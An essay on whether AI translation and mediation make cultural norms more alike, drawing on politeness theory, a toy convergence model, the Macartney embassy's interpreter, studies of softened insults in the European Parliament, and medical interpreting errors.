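# Whether AI translation and mediation make the norms of different cultures more alike

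## What an intermediary can change, and what it means for norms to converge

AI translation is the use of software to turn speech or writing in one language into another. The software is now mostly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own. AI mediation is broader, since a mediating system may also advise the two sides, rewrite their messages or propose wording. Both involve an intermediary, a person or system through which two parties communicate. Human interpreters have always had some influence over how polite, blunt or morally loaded a message sounds to the recipient. With AI, a handful of systems do this work for a very large number of people, which raises the question of whether cultures will grow more alike in their ideas about how people should speak and behave. That outcome is called homogenization, a reduction over time in the differences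 between cultures' own norms.

### A refusal in translation

Suppose Hiroshi Ogawa, a manager in Tokyo, invites the team to dinner after work, and Megan, an American employee who reports to him, replies, "Hi Hiroshi, thanks for the invite! I can't make Thursday, I already have plans. Have fun, Megan." Most American readers would not find this rude. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) had a language model translate American workplace emails into Japanese, including a similar one in which an employee declines an after-hours work event.

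The translator has to decide how to address Hiroshi. Japanese business etiquette calls for the surname with a respectful suffix (-san, or the more deferential -sama) or with a job title, such as *buchō* for a department head. A bare "Hiroshi" could offend, but "Ogawa-buchō" expresses a respect for rank that Megan's email does not, and that she may not feel.

"I can't make Thursday" is a direct refusal, which Tenzer and colleagues note can seem brusque or presumptuous in Japanese. A Japanese subordinate might instead write that Thursday is "a little difficult" and leave the manager to infer the refusal. This is mitigation, wording that softens the force of an utterance. But if Ogawa is used to Americans and expects them to be plain, he may read the softened refusal as a maybe and book a seat.

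Whether to add an apology is the hardest of these decisions, because Megan did not make one. A suffix is mostly a matter of form, but an apology tells Ogawa that Megan regrets something, or even that she has let him down. If the translator leaves it out, Megan may seem not to care, but putting it in attributes to her an apology she never made. The translator also has to choose a level of formality, because Japanese verb endings mark one and nothing in the English determines which to use.

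### Norms and face

A norm is a shared expectation about how one should speak or act, and Megan's email touches three kinds. Politeness norms concern respect, such as whether an employee may call a manager by first name. Pragmatic norms concern how people express their intentions, and so how a listener recognizes a no. In an example from Tenzer and colleagues, someone asks a coworker whether a report will be ready by 5 p.m. An American who expects to miss the deadline might answer "No", while a Japanese employee might signal hesitation with a phrase that literally means "It is possible". Translated word for word, that phrase would read almost like a promise.

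Moral norms concern right and wrong. Here the moral question is whether an employee owes the team an evening, or whether private plans are reason enough to stay away. A translator can change the form of address without affecting that question. The apology bears more on it, because someone who apologizes for having plans partly concedes that they should have been free.

Linguists usually explain the need for softening through face, the public self-image that people want others to accept. The standard theory comes from *Politeness* (1987), in which Brown and Levinson studied Tamil in south India, Tzeltal in Mexico and English in Britain and the United States, and argued that the same principles underlie polite speech in all three languages. They divided face into negative face, a person's want that others not impede their actions, and positive face, the want that at least some others find their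 wants desirable (quoted in Chen, *Chinese Politeness*). An employee who would like to keep Thursday evening free has a negative-face want. A manager who hopes the team will like the idea of dinner has a positive-face want.

A face-threatening act is an utterance that endangers the self-image of the speaker or the listener. Megan's refusal is one because it shows Ogawa that she does not want what he wants, or not enough to change her plans. The invitation was arguably one too. According to an explanation of the theory from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, refusing a specific request is harder than not doing something nobody asked for, so the request itself puts the listener in a difficult position.

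English speakers also take trouble to refuse politely. In one recorded conversation that Chen reproduces, a speaker turns down a cup of coffee. The speaker laughs, says "Well that's awfully sweet of you", then "I don't think I can make it", and finally gives an explanation about a newspaper advertisement and a telephone. The speaker thus delays the refusal, shows appreciation and gives a reason. The two offices differ in which softening devices people expect, how many, and toward whom.

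Scholars dispute whether the difference is only one of degree. Brown and Levinson's claim to universality drew heavy criticism, as Chen recounts, some of it from scholars of Japanese. Hill and colleagues proposed in 1986 that politeness in American English depends mainly on volition, in which speakers choose how much courtesy to use. In Japanese, they proposed, it depends mainly on discernment (*wakimae*), in which speakers read the relative rank and relationship of the people present and use the forms that fit. If that is right, a single politeness score for both languages combines two somewhat different things. Such scores are still useful for showing the direction of a change, but a message that scores 0.7 in Japanese may not feel the same to its recipient as one that scores 0.7 in English.

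### Four policies and what readers receive

An intermediary that handles such choices in a regular way has, in effect, a policy. There are four to consider.

With carry-over, the translation keeps the sender's norms. Ogawa reads something like "Hiroshi, thank you for inviting me. I cannot come on Thursday", in correct Japanese that no Japanese subordinate would write. Translation scholars call this interference, and it is one source of translationese, the measurable features that distinguish translated text from text first written in the same language. With adaptation, the intermediary changes the message to follow the receiver's norms, so the message addresses Ogawa by his title, apologizes, and only hints that the sender can't come.

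Neutralization is a loss of stylistic extremes. Megan's exclamation mark and her "have fun" disappear, and a very deferential message going the other way loses most of its honorifics. Both come out as medium-polite business prose. In *座談会：AI時代に考える翻訳のこれから* (2026), a roundtable in Keio University's magazine 三田評論オンライン, the translation scholar Masaru Yamada said that older machine translation could only produce average renderings and that the automatic translations on the social network X may still be like that, but that users of generative AI can now ask for whatever style they like. This was a practitioner's remark, not a measurement, but it suggests that neutralization may depend as much on how people set up a system as on the technology.

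Finally, an intermediary can introduce norms that neither party holds. For example, a model that tends to be warm might add a line about the manager's thoughtfulness to any refusal, in either direction. Nobody could tell from a single message whether this was neutralization, clumsy adaptation, or the model's own norm. One can find out by giving the model messages from both ends of the scale and comparing where the outputs fall on it.

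As a fictional example, suppose that refusals typically score 0.4 in culture A and 0.7 in culture B on a politeness scale from 0 to 1. Suppose also that the neutralizing intermediary moves every message's score halfway toward 0.5, and that the intermediary with its own norm rewrites every message to score 0.8.

| Policy | B's readers receive from A | A's readers receive from B | Gap between A's and B's own norms, no uptake | Gap after one round of 10% uptake |
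|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-over | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.240 |
| Adaptation | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| Neutralization | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.255 |
| Own norm (0.8) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.270 |

Under adaptation, every refusal that B's readers see scores 0.7, whether it came from a neighbour or from abroad. But people in A still write to each other at 0.4, and however many emails are translated, the column without uptake stays at 0.30. Someone who looked only at texts in B's language would wrongly conclude that the cultural difference had vanished.

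Uptake means that people adopt, in their own speech or writing, a norm they met through an intermediary. A crude way to model it is to let each culture's norm *n* move some fraction *u* of the way toward the average score *r* of the translated messages it receives:

new *n* = *n* + *u* × (*r* − *n*)

With *u* at 0.1, carry-over raises A from 0.40 to 0.43 and lowers B from 0.70 to 0.67, so the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.24. An intermediary that writes everything at 0.8 raises A to 0.44 and B to 0.71. The gap shrinks less, to 0.27, but both cultures move toward 0.8, a level of politeness that neither had. With adaptation, neither norm changes, because readers receive what they already expect.

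So how much an intermediary changes messages is a poor guide to how it affects cultures. In this example, adaptation changes A's way of writing more than anything except the 0.8 model does, but it doesn't affect anyone's norms. Carry-over closes the gap fastest, even though it doesn't change the scores.

In one variation, B reads a great deal from A while A reads almost nothing from B. Carry-over then moves only B, and the cultures converge because B eventually adopts A's norm of 0.4. In another, the intermediary adapts to a stereotype of B. If it writes as though B's norm were 0.85, B drifts up to 0.715 and the gap widens to 0.315.

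Real readers are less passive than those the formula describes. Ogawa might see a hundred blunt refusals from Americans, conclude that this is how Americans write, and keep apologizing to his own boss. In that case he has learned about a foreign norm without adopting it, and *u* is close to zero.

### Literal translation or adaptation

Translators faced a version of this problem long before computers. A literal translation keeps the sender's norms, which may offend the reader. An adapted translation avoids the offence, but the reader never learns that the sender's culture does things differently. After a year of adapted emails, Ogawa might be surprised by how Megan communicates when he meets her.

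The American linguist Eugene Nida favored effect, arguing in 1964 that a good translation should get a response from its readers equivalent to the one the original got from its own. Megan's note would strike an American manager as friendly and ordinary, so the Japanese version should strike Ogawa the same way, which probably requires the title and the apology. House (2001), in *Translation Quality Assessment*, objected that nobody had found a satisfactory way to measure an equivalent response, despite ingenious reading-aloud tests and rating procedures. Asking native speakers to judge a translation's tone, as Tenzer and colleagues later did, measures at least part of what Nida had in mind.

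In 1995, Lawrence Venuti argued against domestication, his term for translation so fluent that a foreign text reads as if a local had written it. He objected that it makes the translator invisible and lets the receiving culture remake foreign writing in its own image, and he wanted translations that let the foreignness show. He was concerned above all with literature translated into English, where the receiving culture was also the more powerful one. The politics look different for an American email translated into Japanese, because preserving its foreignness brings American directness into a Japanese office, while domestication protects the local norm.

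House distinguishes overt from covert translation. An overt translation presents itself as a translation and lets readers "eavesdrop", in House's word, on the original in its own setting. A covert translation is meant to work in the receiving culture as the original did at home, so the translator may apply a cultural filter, adjusting the text for known differences in convention between the two communities. House wanted translators to base the filter on empirical research rather than intuition, and to assume that the two cultures are compatible unless there is evidence that they are not. This is a sensible guard against a translator who writes at 0.85 for a culture whose norm is 0.7, but the research it requires does not exist for most pairs of cultures.

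An email about dinner would presumably call for covert translation, which House described as "more deceptive" than the overt kind. House also held that only overt translation transfers anything from one culture to the other, because covert translation replaces foreign conventions with local equivalents. This agrees with the adaptation row of the table, where nobody's norms change. In *An Interview with Juliane House* (Rajan, 2025), House recommended overt translation with prefaces and footnotes for texts heavy with culture, such as folk tales. Notes avoid the dilemma by giving the reader both the foreign usage and an explanation of it, but busy managers seem less likely to read them in email.

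### The argument that norms will converge

The case for expecting homogenization from AI intermediaries has five premises:

1. Intermediaries alter the messages that pass through them.
2. The alterations have a consistent direction.
3. They affect norms and not only wording.
4. People take up the altered norms in their own speech and writing.
5. A few systems do this across many language pairs.

If all five premises hold, the norms of many cultures should become more alike. Megan's email makes premise 1 easy to accept, but why the argument needs it is less obvious. A translator that altered nothing could still make two cultures' norms more alike, as the carry-over row shows. The cause would then be contact between the cultures, which the translator only made possible. The argument about AI requires that the system itself shift messages in a direction they would not otherwise have taken.

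The push also has to be systematic. If half of the messages that reach B come out at 0.6 and half at 0.8, readers still see 0.7 on average and have nothing to drift toward. House proposed in 2001 that texts written for readers everywhere seem culturally neutral but bring anglophone norms into other languages. If that is right, some of what looks like neutralization is a push toward English norms.

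Premise 3 rules out trivial changes. Replacing "Hi" with a standard Japanese opening formula is trivial because no one's view of what subordinates owe their superiors depends on it. Adding an apology is less likely to be trivial, and changing how strongly a message condemns somebody is less likely still.

Uptake is probably the weakest part of the argument. It can be observed only in what people write without an intermediary, possibly years later, when films, schooling and foreign colleagues have also influenced them. Any effect also has to be compared with what would have happened without a translator. Megan and Ogawa would most likely have written to each other in English, and Ogawa would have had to follow its conventions as well as he could. A system that lets him write in Japanese might slow the spread of anglophone norms even if its translations lean toward them.

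The last premise distinguishes AI from human interpreters. Thousands of interpreters have different habits, which partly cancel out, and each pair of cultures may settle on its own compromise. A single model that writes everything at 0.8 pulls every culture toward 0.8. But people who share a system don't necessarily share a style, and if Yamada is right about what users can do with instructions, one model could produce a great many styles.

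A few AI systems now translate for very large numbers of people. In April 2026 Google reported that over 1 billion people a month use it for help with translation, that they translate around 1 trillion words a month, and that its service covers almost 250 languages and more than 60,000 possible pairs. Its app also translates live speech on phones and headphones in over 70 languages, and more than a third of those sessions now last longer than five minutes (Kapur, 2026, *Google Translate rolls out new upgrades for iOS and Android*). The Chinese company iFLYTEK has begun advance sales in Japan of earbuds that translate calls and online meetings in real time (ケータイ Watch, 2026, *「iFLYTEK AI翻訳イヤホン」登場、通話やオンライン会議をリアルタイム翻訳*), although *How do translation earbuds actually work?* (Egbon, 2026) advises readers to expect less from such devices than their makers advertise. On social platforms, people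 often get translations without asking. Over half a billion users on each of Facebook and Instagram watch AI-translated videos every week, according to the trade site PPC Land, and YouTube reported that more than 6 million people a day watched at least ten minutes of automatically dubbed video in December 2025. X began translating posts for users worldwide on 7 April 2026, with an option to turn the feature off (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Its head of product had called the feature's launch in Japan a few weeks earlier "the largest cultural exchange event in history", but Unseen Japan found some people there asking whether it was causing more friction than harmony.

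## Interpreters in diplomacy and parliament: the Macartney embassy and the European Parliament

Scholars have studied how human interpreters handle rank, refusals and insults. A British embassy to China in 1793 depended almost entirely on one interpreter, whose letters survive. The European Parliament employs many interpreters and publishes recordings of both them and the speakers, so anyone who knows two of its languages can compare a speech with its interpretation.

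### Li Zibiao at the Qing court

In 1793 George III sent Lord Macartney to the Qianlong emperor to ask for better terms of trade. According to *When translating Chinese into English could be dangerous*, the South China Morning Post's review of Henrietta Harrison's book *The Perils of Interpreting* (2021), Macartney did not want an interpreter from the Guangzhou trade, who might have commercial interests, or a Jesuit in Beijing, who might put his order first. His deputy, George Leonard Staunton, searched Europe and found Li Zibiao in Naples, at a college that trained young Chinese men as Catholic priests.

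Li came from a Catholic family in the northwest of China and had left for Italy as a boy in 1773. The Qing government prohibited both Christianity and travel to the West (Song-Chuan Chen, 2024, *Henrietta Harrison. The Perils of Interpreting*), so Li took a considerable risk by appearing in Beijing. Macartney had avoided interpreters with commercial interests, and money doesn't seem to have been what attracted Li. The embassy had budgeted £150 for him, but the only payment for Li in its accounts is £6 for buttons (Lawrence Wang-chi Wong, 王, 2020, *「今爾國使臣之意，欲任聽夷人傳教？」*). The college had agreed to let its priests travel with the British only as far as Macao. According to Staunton, Li went on to Beijing because the British promised to do everything they could for China's persecuted Catholics.

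Macartney and Li spoke Italian to each other. An extract from Harrison's book on the Wolfson History Prize website describes the audience with the emperor, at which Macartney knelt and spoke in Italian while Li, in a British uniform and a powdered wig, knelt behind him and translated his words into Chinese. Neither Macartney nor the emperor could check his translation. Li had given his name as Plum, the meaning of *li*. In writing, he worked mainly between Chinese and Latin. Pamela Crossley's review of the book in the London Review of Books mentions that Qing officials thought his Chinese rough.

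Other people besides Li changed the wording of messages. Wong shows that the Qing court altered the British list of gifts and had the king's letter translated again. Two French missionaries in Beijing, Louis de Poirot and Nicolas Raux, translated one of the emperor's two edicts to George III into Latin, and Poirot later told Macartney that they had inserted expressions of respect for the king. In its English version of the other edict, the embassy translated *tianchao* as "this country", while later translators used "Celestial Court" or "Celestial dynasty". Crossley credits Li with most of the translation of the emperor's letters, but Poirot's account shows that this cannot be true of the edict that he and Raux translated. The Chinese *yi* could be translated as "foreigners" or "barbarians", and Li preferred "foreigners", according to the South China Morning Post.

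These changes brought the emperor's letters closer to what one European court expected from another. Because of this adaptation, the British government did not learn from the letters how low the emperor ranked its king.

### The request for the Catholics

On 3 October 1793 Macartney sent Heshen, the emperor's chief minister, a note with six requests, including trade at Zhoushan, Ningbo and Tianjin, a warehouse in Beijing, and lower duties. The emperor refused all six. He also refused a seventh, to let foreigners preach freely in China, which astonished Macartney, who had made no request about religion.

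Historians long attributed the refusal to the emperor's suspicions or to hostile gossip from Portuguese missionaries. In 1996 the Italian scholar Michele Fatica found in church archives that Li had made the request himself. Wong quotes two letters in which Li says so. In December 1793 Li wrote that the embassy had seemed to have little hope, so he had asked the emperor to let Chinese Catholics practise their religion in safety. Two months later he added that he had made this request orally, alongside the written ones, and had argued that Catholicism did not conflict with Chinese law and made people more obedient to the government. Crossley instead writes that Li added the request to Macartney's petition. Li's own account is probably better evidence, though the Chinese text of the petition, which might settle the matter, has never been found.

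Li's request was also milder than the one the emperor refused. Li wanted protection for Chinese believers, but the edict ruled out preaching by foreigners. Wong suggests that Heshen garbled the request when he passed it on, or that the emperor exaggerated it to exclude missionaries altogether. Poirot and Raux changed it again in their Latin translation. They took the forbidden religion to be the Church of England and wrote that the ambassador wished to spread "your English religion", which Li, a Catholic priest, would hardly have requested.

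On 21 October Macartney insisted to Songyun, the official escorting the embassy south, that there was no clergyman of any kind in his party, evidently forgetting that his interpreter, Li, was one. Li had to interpret a denial that would have exposed him. In Songyun's report to the emperor, Macartney admits having asked that Westerners already living in China be allowed to keep practising their religion, and denies only that he wanted the English to do so in Beijing. Macartney's journal contains no such admission. Wong concludes that Li invented it, and notes that Harrison also thinks Li probably altered the conversation. Songyun was satisfied and told Macartney that he need not be afraid.

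Harrison argues in *A faithful interpreter?* that Li was in effect a mediator who went back and forth between the parties so that each could accept the other's position and the talks could end more or less successfully. As the only interpreter present, he had significant power, so his own interests and loyalties could affect the negotiations. Harrison considers it his achievement that both Macartney and the Qing officials accepted him in this role and that he survived.

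It worked partly because Macartney did not know that anyone had made a request in his name, and the Qing officials were unaware of his ignorance. If Li had interpreted the conversation with Songyun faithfully, he might have faced prison or worse, and the embassy might have faced a serious quarrel. The original request is harder to defend, because it used the ambassador's authority for a purpose he had not approved. But the British had also made Li a promise, and Wong found no sign that they tried to keep it.

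Any interpreter could do only so much. *The Qianlong Emperor's Letter to George III* (Harrison, 2017) shows from the Qing archives that the emperor understood the British demands once he had them in Chinese. He discarded a formulaic reply that his officials had drafted, rejected the demands on their merits, and warned his coastal governors that England was "stronger and fiercer" than the other Western countries. Afterwards, Macartney and the officials who accompanied him south sent reports home suggesting that their talks had gone remarkably well, although the emperor had conceded nothing.

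One embassy is weak evidence about norms, because Li's changes followed from his faith and his predicament, and another interpreter would have made different ones. Macartney did show one small sign of learning a foreign norm. The emperor's reply had treated the requests as Macartney's own rather than the king's, and Songyun explained that this spared the king a refusal. Macartney wrote to Heshen that he understood it as "a style of Chinese respect". In the same note he blamed the translators rather than the emperor for the coldness of the reply, a courtesy close to the one Songyun had described.

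### Insults in the European Parliament

In February 2010 Nigel Farage, a member of the European Parliament for the Eurosceptic UK Independence Party (UKIP), told Herman Van Rompuy, the new President of the European Council, that he had "the charisma of a damp rag". The speech made the Polish interpreting scholar Magdalena Bartłomiejczyk wonder how interpreters handle such remarks. In *Face threats in interpreting* (2016), she compared speeches by British Eurosceptics with their Polish interpretations.

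Bartłomiejczyk's *Parliamentary impoliteness and the interpreter's gender* covers every plenary speech that Farage, John Bufton and Godfrey Bloom gave between September 2008 and the end of 2012, 218 speeches lasting 5 hours and 13 minutes. She found 293 impoliteness events in them, about one every 64 seconds. An impoliteness event typically contains several face-threatening acts aimed at a single target, such as an official, an institution or a country. Because criticism is normal in a parliament, she counted only attacks that went beyond it, for example on somebody's intellect or ethnicity. When in doubt, she often checked whether the audience had heckled or laughed.

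| What the interpreter did | Share of events | English | Polish, translated back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softened | 62.5% | "Your henchman Olli Rehn, who is here today" | "Today with us is Olli Rehn" |
| Kept | 22.9% | "complete nonsense" | "complete nonsense" |
| Removed | 10.2% | "you know nothing of financial markets" | (nothing) |
| Strengthened | 4.4% | "Her appointment is an embarrassment for Britain" | "surely a huge embarrassment for Great Britain" |

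Interpreters therefore weakened almost three quarters of the attacks. They strengthened only 13, and Bartłomiejczyk thinks they did so mostly to make up for something they had weakened elsewhere in the same speech. They never added an attack of their own.

In a summary for the Chartered Institute of Linguists, Bartłomiejczyk gives an example that combines several techniques. A UKIP member tells Martin Schulz, then a leading Socialist in the Parliament, "I want you sacked, Mr Schulz, as well – I want you all fired!" In Polish this becomes more of a gloomy prediction than a threat: Mr Schulz "will lose his job" too, and "we all will". The interpreter drops "I want", so nobody is demanding the sacking, and softens "sacked" to "lose his job". The interpreter also refers to Schulz in the third person and changes "you all" to "we all", which includes the speaker among those who will lose their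 jobs.

Interpreters also soften remarks by making them impersonal. When a speaker refuses to leave the chamber and tells the chair "you must have me escorted out, sir!", the interpreter says that "one will have to escort me out". Omission is probably the most common technique. When a speaker predicts that a new EU body will consist of "ignorant bureaucrats, Scandinavian housewives, Bulgarian mafia and Romanian peg-makers", the interpreter mentions halfwits and housewives, leaves out every nationality, and finishes with "I don't know who else".

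Interpreters sometimes also had to change a speaker's words to stay faithful to the original. One speaker referred to the Parliament's president as "Mr Buzek", which is neutral in English. Polish etiquette requires using a high official's title, so a literal translation would have sounded rude, and the interpreter said "President Buzek" instead. This is the same adjustment as changing "Hiroshi" to "Ogawa-buchō", and Bartłomiejczyk rightly says that it preserves the original's effect.

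She also tested whether women soften more than men, as some linguists would predict. Women had interpreted 80 of the 126 speeches that contained impoliteness events, and men the other 46. She scored each event 0 if the interpreter kept its force, −1 for softening, −2 for removal and +1 for strengthening. The women averaged −0.73 and the men −0.89, the opposite of the prediction, but the difference was not statistically significant. Magnifico and Defrancq had found in 2016 that male interpreters of French speeches in the same Parliament toned down far more of the undisguised attacks than their female colleagues did.

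### Experiments with scripted rudeness

In *Interpreting impoliteness and over-politeness*, Xiang, Zheng and Feng gave eleven professional interpreters and eleven students the same two conversations to interpret. Two lecturers played a Chinese businessman and his British guest, who haggle over a discount. Later, as they say goodbye, the host presses a painting on his guest. The script contained eleven lines that ten bilingual linguists had rated from 1 (extremely impolite) to 9 (extremely over-polite). Five were impolite, including the host's remark that "the foreigner is so cunning" (1.3). Six were over-polite, including his insistence that the guest accept the painting (8.5).

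Literal interpreting made up 7% of the professionals' solutions for these lines and 28% of the students'. The professionals also left out more lines entirely, 38 to the students' 26. In interviews straight afterwards, they described 29 of those omissions as deliberate, giving reasons such as "may offend the other side". The students mostly left lines out because they did not know how to translate the phrase. Some interpreters called the cunning foreigner "a smart businessman". When the guest said "I feel very awkward about taking this painting", one student told the host that it was a great honour to take it, which turned a refusal into an acceptance.

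The linguists then judged that over 90% of the professional interpreters' techniques, and about three quarters of the students', had reduced the threat to face. The figures were nearly the same for impolite and over-polite lines. Xiang and colleagues recorded the direction of each change but not its size, and their sample was only eleven lines.

Wang (2025), in *The Speaker Is Being Impolite. How Is the Interpreter Interpreting That?*, had eighteen conference interpreters interpret one of Farage's speeches. They too mostly softened the attacks and seldom strengthened them. But the more experienced interpreters softened less and stayed closer to what Farage said, the opposite of what Xiang and colleagues found. The setting may explain the difference. Someone trying to close a deal presumably wants a tactful interpreter, while a politician who insults an opponent on purpose gains little if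 the interpreter softens the insult. More experienced interpreters might then be better at judging what the speaker wants, although neither experiment was designed to test that.

### Why interpreters soften

Interpreters in the Parliament talk while they listen, often to fast and densely worded speeches, so some insults must disappear because the interpreter missed them. One UKIP member said that he did not trust a place that gives "a veneer of democracy". The Polish version was "I believe in real democracy", and Bartłomiejczyk suspects that the interpreter had caught only the word "democracy". Such misses could even bias interpretation toward mildness, since a dropped word usually weakens an insult.

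Time pressure can't be the whole explanation, though. Some softening takes longer to say than the original, as when "They don't believe in what you're saying" became a remark that the supporters "did not particularly believe" it, introduced by "I even had the impression". The interpreters in the business experiment did not have to talk over anyone, and they softened too. When working into Chinese, the professionals spent longer per word on the delicate lines than on the rest, and explained that they were weighing how the Chinese side would take them. Wang's interpreters said they had been forced into their omissions but had intended the softening. Time pressure probably explains many of the omissions in simultaneous interpreting, but little else.

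Self-protection is a more plausible motive when the interpreter sits at the table. Interpreters normally say "I" when the speaker does, so they have to voice offensive words in the first person. When the Chinese host became insistent about the painting, several professionals switched to "he insists that". One told Xiang and colleagues, "I don't want to offend the client myself." In a Polish experiment by Łyda, Warchał and Jackiewicz, trainee interpreters were at least four times as likely to make criticism or praise less direct when its target was a group they belonged to. Li's invented admission to Songyun is an extreme case, because he was protecting his life. An interpreter in a parliamentary booth runs much less risk, although Bartłomiejczyk thinks the formal punishments Farage and Bloom received for their language may have made interpreters more cautious.

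Professional guidance also gives conference interpreters some room to soften what speakers say. In his 1952 handbook, Jean Herbert advised them to tone down offensive phrases that "may go further than the speaker intended", and in a popular 1998 manual, Roderick Jones, an EU interpreter, allows them to "take the sting out of a meeting". Herbert did not consider speakers who intended the offence. The code of the international association of conference interpreters does not settle whether they may soften a speaker's words. Community interpreters, who work in places such as courts and hospitals, have clearer instructions not to act as censors. Yet researchers have also observed softening in courtrooms and asylum hearings, so the looser norms of conference work seem to permit the habit more than cause it.

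The remaining reason for softening is the wish to keep the peace, which Herbert considered part of the interpreter's mission and which the professionals in the business experiment often cited. This makes sense where both parties want an agreement, but even there it can do harm. Xiang and colleagues cite studies of business visits and conferences in which interpreters left out face-threatening remarks and so made the misunderstanding and tension worse. In the Parliament, softening also protects the officials whom a minority party is attacking, and Bartłomiejczyk notes that one could read it as siding with the institution.

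It is difficult to tell whether interpreters are keeping the peace or protecting themselves, since both motives lead to the same Polish sentence. The main evidence comes from interviews, and people tend to give the more flattering reason. One motive probably doesn't explain every case, because interpreters face quite different pressures in the booth, in business meetings and at the Qing court.

### The listener's norms or the middle

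The UKIP speeches cannot show whether softening brings a message closer to the listener's norms or only makes it more moderate. Bartłomiejczyk chose the speakers for their rudeness, so every message started out very rude, and she studied only interpretation from English into Polish. It is also not clear that Polish listeners expect gentler politics, since she mentions research on aggressive language in both the Polish and British parliaments. If Polish norms are no milder, the interpreters were following the European Parliament's etiquette or their own.

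Studies that include polite messages are more informative. In an experiment by Knapp-Potthoff, three language students interpreted telephone calls asking someone to return an overdue library book, in versions that ranged from polite to rude. The interpreters left out much of both the politeness and the impoliteness, which Knapp-Potthoff called "levelling of politeness". The Polish trainees likewise made both praise and criticism less direct. Both results look like neutralization, which researchers have since also measured in AI translators.

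In the Chinese-English experiment, the interpreters toned down both kinds of line, which seems to fit the same pattern. But all six over-polite lines were in Chinese, and pressing a gift on a guest several times is normal manners in China. An interpreter who tones that down for an English listener may be moving it to the middle of the scale or to existing English norms, and the experiment can't show which. The professionals clearly adapted some lines to the listener's culture, adding "please" and "I'm sorry" and replacing greetings with ones used there. One turned "You, at such a senior age, must be exhausted" into a hope that the guest had enjoyed the trip.

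A later study, *Addressing others through an interpreter* (Bartłomiejczyk, 2022), suggests that interpreters soften ordinary debate less. Bartłomiejczyk took all the Polish and English speeches from seven heated debates about Poland, interpreted in both directions, and counted how often speakers addressed someone directly, by "you" or by a title. The interpretations contained 16% fewer of these forms than the originals, but they were also 14% shorter overall. Interpreters kept 338 hostile forms of address and dropped 220, whereas they dropped slightly more neutral ones than they kept.

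She had expected the opposite. But the count is narrower than the one in the UKIP study, because it would miss an insult that became milder but kept its "you". When the British Conservative Syed Kamall accused his colleagues of wanting to "gang up" on the Polish government, the interpreter said they wanted to accuse it of something, and the form of address was counted as unchanged. So the two studies are compatible, but the figure of three quarters should not be applied to parliamentary speech in general.

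The studies suggest that interpreters adapt whatever has a fixed convention, such as titles and greetings, and moderate both attacks and compliments. On the model in the previous section, both habits would slow convergence compared with carry-over. None of these researchers examined whether Polish members of the Parliament came to speak differently after years of hearing interpreters soften Farage's speeches.

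Interpreters also differ a good deal from one another. Well over twenty worked on the UKIP speeches. One removed all four attacks from a speech, while the speech with the most attacks, eleven, received a total score of only −4. Listeners could not have known which kind of interpreter they were hearing.

But people can ask an interpreter, or each other, what was meant. In one of the debates about Poland, the Liberal leader Guy Verhofstadt asked the Polish prime minister, Beata Szydło, whether she would follow the opinion of the Venice Commission, a body of constitutional experts. The interpreter turned the question into advice to follow it. Szydło did not answer the question, and Verhofstadt asked again. Macartney also asked, but the only person who could have told him what had happened was the interpreter translating his question.

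## Interpreters in the hospital consultation

When a patient and a doctor need an interpreter, neither can usually tell whether the interpreter has passed on everything. Unlike the European Parliament, hospitals rarely record their interpreters, so the evidence about hospital interpreting comes mostly from interviews and from visits that researchers got permission to record.

### A newborn's check-up

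For *I am not a robot!*, Hsieh (2008) shadowed two Mandarin interpreters in the American Midwest, recorded 12 medical visits and interviewed 26 interpreters of 17 languages. In several of the exchanges Hsieh prints, the patient is Paula (a pseudonym), who has brought her new baby for a first check-up. Her interpreter, Christie, knows her from prenatal appointments. The provider, Heather, has met neither of them.

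Heather asks whether this is Paula's first baby, and Christie answers "No, the second one" without interpreting the question. When Heather then asks whether it is a boy or a girl, Christie asks Paula and passes on her reply. Christie's first answer was right and saved a few seconds, but Paula had no chance to correct it or say anything about the older child.

Paula had also told Christie that she was concerned about the baby losing weight. After Heather asks about feeding, Christie asks Paula in Chinese whether she didn't want to raise this with the doctor. Paula says yes, and Christie words the question for her, giving the birth weight and a loss of about 6 ounces. Heather replies that 6 ounces is normal, which Christie shortens to "She said it's normal." Without Christie's prompt, Paula might never have asked, but Christie gave Heather only the figures and left out Paula's concern. Christie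 could also easily have made a substitution here, for example by converting the ounces into grams incorrectly.

Interpreters also add explanations. When another provider asked whether a patient had ever heard of Equal, the interpreter explained that Equal is an American brand of sugar substitute. Without that explanation, the question would have meant little to someone who didn't know the brand.

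Doctors often end an explanation by asking whether the patient has understood. *Interpreter-mediated diabetes consultations* describes a doctor who explained at length how kidneys work and then asked, "So, reasonably well understood?" The interpreter said "Mm" without translating the question, and the doctor moved on to dialysis. In another visit, a son replied that his mother had understood, while she said nothing. The usual recommendation is to ask patients to repeat the information in their own words. None of the doctors did this, though it would have exposed the problem.

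### Counting errors in real visits

The best-known figures come from the American paediatrician Glenn Flores. For *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences* (2012), Flores, Abreu and colleagues recorded Spanish-speaking families at the two largest paediatric emergency departments in Massachusetts. Some visits had a professional interpreter, some had an ad hoc one (an untrained person, such as a relative or staff member), and some had none. In 57 visits they found 1,884 errors, about 33 per visit, and judged that 18% could have affected care.

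| Interpreter | Visits | Share of errors that could have affected care |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | 20 | 12% |
| Ad hoc | 27 | 22% |
| None | 10 | 20% |

Without an interpreter, clinicians can make errors because they rely on whatever they know of the patient's language. In *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, Kwan, Jeemi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 37 studies and mention one in which clinicians made such errors even with a hospital interpreter on the case. Sometimes the interpreter was out of the room, and sometimes the interpreter was present but did not correct them.

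Among the professionals, more training went with fewer errors, but more years of experience did not. Those with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors per visit, of which 2% could have affected care. Those with less training made a median of 33, of which 12% could have affected care. Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate of one potentially harmful error every four visits for the group with more training and four per visit for the group with less. These estimates are imprecise because they come from only 20 professionally interpreted visits.

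Other researchers have reported very different rates, and so did Flores. In a smaller study from 2003, Flores and colleagues found about 31 errors per visit, nearly the same as in 2012, but judged that 63% of them could have had consequences. The two percentages differ either because the errors were not equally serious or because the coders did not judge them equally strictly. The coders decided from transcripts whether an error "could have affected care", and neither figure is a count of children who came to harm.

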